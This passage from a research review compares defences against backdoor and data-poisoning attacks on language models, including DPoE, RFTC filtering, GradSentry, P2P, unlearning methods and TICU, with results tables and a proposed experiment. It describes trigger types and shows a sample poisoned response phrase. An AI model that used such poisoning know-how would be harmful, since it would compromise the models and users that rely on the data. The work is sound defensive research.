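| No defence | 90.4% / 97.6% | 82.5% / 99.3% | 94.4% / 99.9% |
| Ordinary training on clean data | 91.2% / 19.7% | 83.5% / 5.9% | 94.5% / 2.2% |
| Product only, no denoising | 90.1% / 21.4% | 82.3% / 11.0% | 90.4% / 5.9% |
| DPoE with R-Drop | 90.3% / 13.6% | 84.4% / 6.2% | 92.7% / 5.8% |
| DPoE with label smoothing | 90.5% / 17.7% | 83.5% / 7.3% | 92.9% / 1.4% |
| DPoE with re-weighting | 90.3% / 14.2% | 84.3% / 7.5% | 93.6% / 6.9% |
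| DPoE with symmetric cross-entropy | 90.6% / 23.2% | 84.0% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 9.0% |

Attack success needs a different baseline here. A clean model put 19.7% of the triggered film reviews in the target class (second row), compared with about 0.7% for a typical clean CIFAR-10 network. With two classes, every mistake on a triggered text counts as a success for the attacker, and paraphrasing a review can also make its meaning less clear. DPoE's 13.6% on SST-2 is therefore no evidence of a remaining backdoor.

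Multiplying the predictions accounted for most of the reduction in attack success. Denoising mainly restored accuracy. On AG News it added two to three points, but accuracy stayed below that of the undefended model. Symmetric cross-entropy raised attack success on all three datasets, and no denoising method was best on every dataset.

BKI, a rival defence, looks for suspicious words and deletes the training texts that contain them. On SST-2 it reduced the word attack's success rate to 13.9%, but the sentence attack still succeeded 99.9% of the time. BKI uses its own detector, so these results don't show how deletion would compare with DPoE if both had the same information.

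DPoE with R-Drop also worked on Llama-2-7B. Average attack success was 3.8% on OffensEval and 14.6% on SST-2, and accuracy was 1.9 and 1.4 points below that of the undefended models. On OffensEval, two of the four attacks never succeeded. A rate of zero is oddly low, because even a clean BERT model makes the same mistake on 5% to 6% of the triggered tweets. It could reflect a new fault, in which the model avoids the target class whenever the trigger appears.

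### Why label removal doesn't carry over to generated text

DPoE needs a fixed list of classes, and Liu and colleagues write that it would need substantial adaptation to work for text generation. The semi-supervised training that DBD and ASD use on images has the same limitation. When these defences remove the label "airplane" from a patched image of a frog, the model has only ten classes to choose from, and the right one is usually obvious. If a defender removes the response to a prompt, the model has to write a new one, which may contain several mistakes.

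MixMatch also averages the class probabilities for two altered copies of a picture. Two correct responses from a language model can use different words, and averaging them word by word doesn't produce a correct response. A defender could compare their meanings instead, but would need a reliable way to do so.

Making altered copies of training inputs is also a problem with text, because changing a sentence can easily change its meaning, while a cropped picture of a frog still shows a frog. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, tried rewriting every training input by translating it into another language and back. On one translation dataset, quality fell from about 52 points to between 37 and 42, and the attacks still succeeded 72% to 82% of the time.

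Discarding a whole response can also waste good data. In the same paper, a poisoned response is often a correct translation followed by "Get out of my way!", so only the last sentence is harmful.

### RFTC: checking the responses

Chen and colleagues use this kind of repeated phrase to find poisoned examples. Their method, RFTC (Reference-Filtration and Tfidf-Clustering), first flags suspicious examples, then checks them and deletes those it confirms are poisoned.

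**Filtering.** A small reference model, which the attacker hasn't backdoored in the same way, answers every prompt. RFTC splits the given response into sentences and calculates what share of each sentence's adjacent word pairs also appear in the reference answer. The lowest share becomes the example's score:

score = min over sentences j of P₂(sentence j, reference answer)

RFTC flags the example if the score is below 10%. Taking the minimum keeps one malicious sentence from hiding in a long, correct response.

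**Clustering.** Many clean responses also fail this test because the reference model translates differently or badly. RFTC therefore turns each flagged response into a list of TF-IDF word weights, which are high for words that are frequent in that response but rare in the others. It then groups the responses into up to ten clusters. Poisoned responses form tight clusters because they share a phrase, while clean ones are scattered. RFTC returns the most scattered cluster to the training set and deletes the rest.

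Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on two Chinese–English translation datasets and on CoQA, a set of questions and answers about short passages. The table shows results averaged over word, word-combination and paraphrase triggers. Quality is ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap with a correct translation, for the translation datasets and the share of outputs that contain the correct answer for CoQA.

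| Dataset | Recall | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, RFTC | Quality, no defence | Quality, RFTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IWSLT2017 translation | 97.0% | 91.0% | 0% | 52.2 | 52.1 |
| WMT18 translation | 99.7% | 86.6% | 0% | 48.6 | 47.8 |
| CoQA | 96.7% | 94.9% | 0% | 67.1% | 67.9% |

The false positive rate was 0.0% in all nine tests, so almost all the deleted examples were poisoned, and keeping them without their responses could have added very little. RFTC missed some poisoned examples. With the paraphrase trigger on IWSLT2017, where 5% of the examples were poisoned, those it missed made up about 0.19% of the original training set, but the attack still failed.

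Filtering and clustering were both necessary. Filtering alone flagged 11% to 14% of the clean IWSLT2017 examples. In a sample of 10,000 examples with a poison rate of 1%, clustering alone flagged 23% to 44% of the clean ones. In the same sample, the full method caught only 65% of the examples poisoned with a word trigger.

RFTC also deletes some data when there is no poison, because it keeps only one of the clusters. It removed 4.7% of the examples from clean IWSLT2017 data, 0.04% from WMT18 and 9.4% from CoQA.

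The reference model can be small. The main translation tests used one with 78 million parameters, about a ninetieth the size of Llama-2-7B, and a larger one barely improved the filter. The type of task is a bigger obstacle. Two good translations of a sentence share many word pairs, but two good answers to an open question may share almost none, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. An attacker who varied the wording of the malicious output might also avoid producing the tight clusters.

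A newer filter examines gradients, the changes an example would make to the model's weights. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned examples produce gradients with higher spectral entropy, meaning the change is spread more evenly over many directions. The filter needs no clustering and takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model, or 17 to 42 minutes for 50,000 examples. The paper tests it on four question-answering datasets.

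### P2P: a second trigger for every input

A defender can also leave the poison in the training set and override its effect. In *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the defender adds a prompt to 20% to 30% of the training texts as a harmless trigger and gives those texts new labels. In a two-class task, for example, label 0 becomes 2 and label 1 becomes 3. After training, the defender adds the prompt to every input and accepts only the new labels as answers. This resembles NAB's stamp on pictures, but P2P needs no flagged subset.

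For generated text, P2P adds a fixed prefix to the original response instead of changing a label, so it doesn't need a list of classes. If a selected example is already poisoned, its malicious response stays unchanged after the prefix. The paper acknowledges that the selected examples may pose a security risk.

Without a defence, six attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded at least 94% of the time. With P2P, the average attack success rate was 7.8% on SST-2, 13.9% on a set of product reviews and 1.0% on AG News. Accuracy changed by less than one point on average.

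P2P also worked on mathematical problems. With Qwen-3-8B, it cut the success rates of five attacks from at least 90% to 0.8% or less, while average accuracy stayed at about 76%. It lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model by 1.5 points. The attacker's target in this task was the fixed answer "0.1", which is closer to a class label than to free text, so these results are weak evidence of how well P2P would work against attacks that produce long or varied responses.

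### Unlearning that moves the trigger

Unlearning doesn't require a class label, since a defender can raise the loss on any response. However, *Don't Shift the Trigger* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that unlearning can create a new backdoor in text classifiers. In a two-class task, making "positive" less likely for a triggered review is the same as making "negative" more likely. If training continues long enough, the trigger becomes a signal for "negative".

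With more than two classes, each unlearning step lowers the score of the class being unlearned and raises each other class's score in proportion to its current probability. The most probable of these other classes gains the most, so the model can learn to associate the trigger with that class instead. Robust Gradient Ascent (RGA) counters this by weakening the unlearning as it proceeds and keeping the model close to a clean pretrained one.

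The usual attack success rate misses this problem because it counts only predictions of the attacker's original target class. A better test adds the trigger to texts from all classes and measures how many the model still classifies correctly.

Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, train the model to ignore the trigger instead. Their method, TICU, uses an existing clustering detector to find suspicious texts, then estimates the trigger from words or phrases that are unusually common in them. It adds this trigger to clean texts x to make triggered copies x′, and minimises

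L = CE(x, y) + [KL(p‖p′) + KL(p′‖p)] + 0.1 · [1 − cos(h, h′)] + 0.05 · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy on the clean text. The second makes the predictions p and p′ for the two versions agree, and the third does the same for their internal representations h and h′. The last keeps the weights θ close to their starting values θ₀.

Chapagain and colleagues tested 45 combinations of model, dataset and attack. They measured the gap between each method's accuracy on triggered texts and that of a model trained only on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the best rival in 30 of the 45 combinations. With Llama-2, film reviews and a paraphrase trigger, the gap was 0.4 points for TICU and 12.1 for the best rival.

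TICU was less effective against the original attack when the trigger was a paraphrase. On a hate-speech dataset, the models still assigned 47% to 62% of the triggered texts from the other class to the target class. Clean models also misclassify paraphrased texts on this dataset, but the paper doesn't report how often they make this particular error, so it is unclear how much of it the backdoor causes. In the worst case, Mistral 7B on AG News classified 47% of paraphrased texts correctly, compared with 79% for the clean model.

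### Different losses for trusted and flagged text

Hu and colleagues' DUP comes close to the two-subset training used on pictures. It makes a copy of the backdoored model and trains the copy with

L = a · CE(trusted texts) − b · KL(copy ‖ original) on flagged texts

The first term preserves accuracy, and the second makes the copy disagree with the original model about flagged texts. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, accuracy averaged 90.7% over four attacks, and attack success averaged 0.5%. The paper doesn't report accuracy on triggered texts. In a two-class task, disagreeing with "positive" means choosing "negative", so these results can't rule out that the trigger now makes the copy choose "negative".

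Without the second term, accuracy stayed high but the backdoor remained. As with CGD's relearning step, this does not test deletion. DUP assumes that the defender received a finished model without its training data, so the defender can't retrain on a filtered set.

Two other papers apply separate losses or subsets to language models that generate responses. *Critical-CoT* (2026) adds a weighted loss on clean examples to a loss on triggered prompts paired with safe responses. Without the clean examples, the model may treat too many ordinary prompts as attacks. In *RapidUn* (2025), the model unlearns a set of poisoned examples while training on a clean set three times as large. The poisoned examples come from data the experimenters poisoned themselves, so this part of the test doesn't depend on a detector.

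A search found no study that compares such training with deleting the flagged data on the same split of a language model's training data, as Zhao and Wressnegger did for images. Chapagain and colleagues include a retrained model, but they train it on the true clean data, not on the data their detector would have kept. They also don't report the detector's precision or recall.

A fair experiment would fix one poisoned dataset and one split, then fine-tune the same pretrained model in several ways:

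| Version | Training data and loss |
|---|---|
| No defence | All examples, ordinary loss |
| Perfect deletion | All examples except the poisoned ones, ordinary loss |
| Deletion | Trusted subset only, ordinary loss |
| Unlearning | Ordinary loss on the trusted subset, and a limited increase in loss on the flagged one |
| New responses | Trusted subset, plus flagged prompts with responses from a model outside the attacker's reach |

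Every version would need the same number of training steps and several random seeds. The experimenter should vary the two kinds of mistake separately, for example by leaving 0%, 1% or 10% of the poison in the trusted subset and flagging 0%, 5% or 20% of the clean examples. The experimenter should also measure attack success, response quality on ordinary prompts, and response quality when every test prompt contains the trigger. If unlearning or new responses beat deletion only when the split misses a lot of poison, a defender with a detector as accurate as RFTC was in its main tests could just delete the flagged examples and repeat the fine-tuning.
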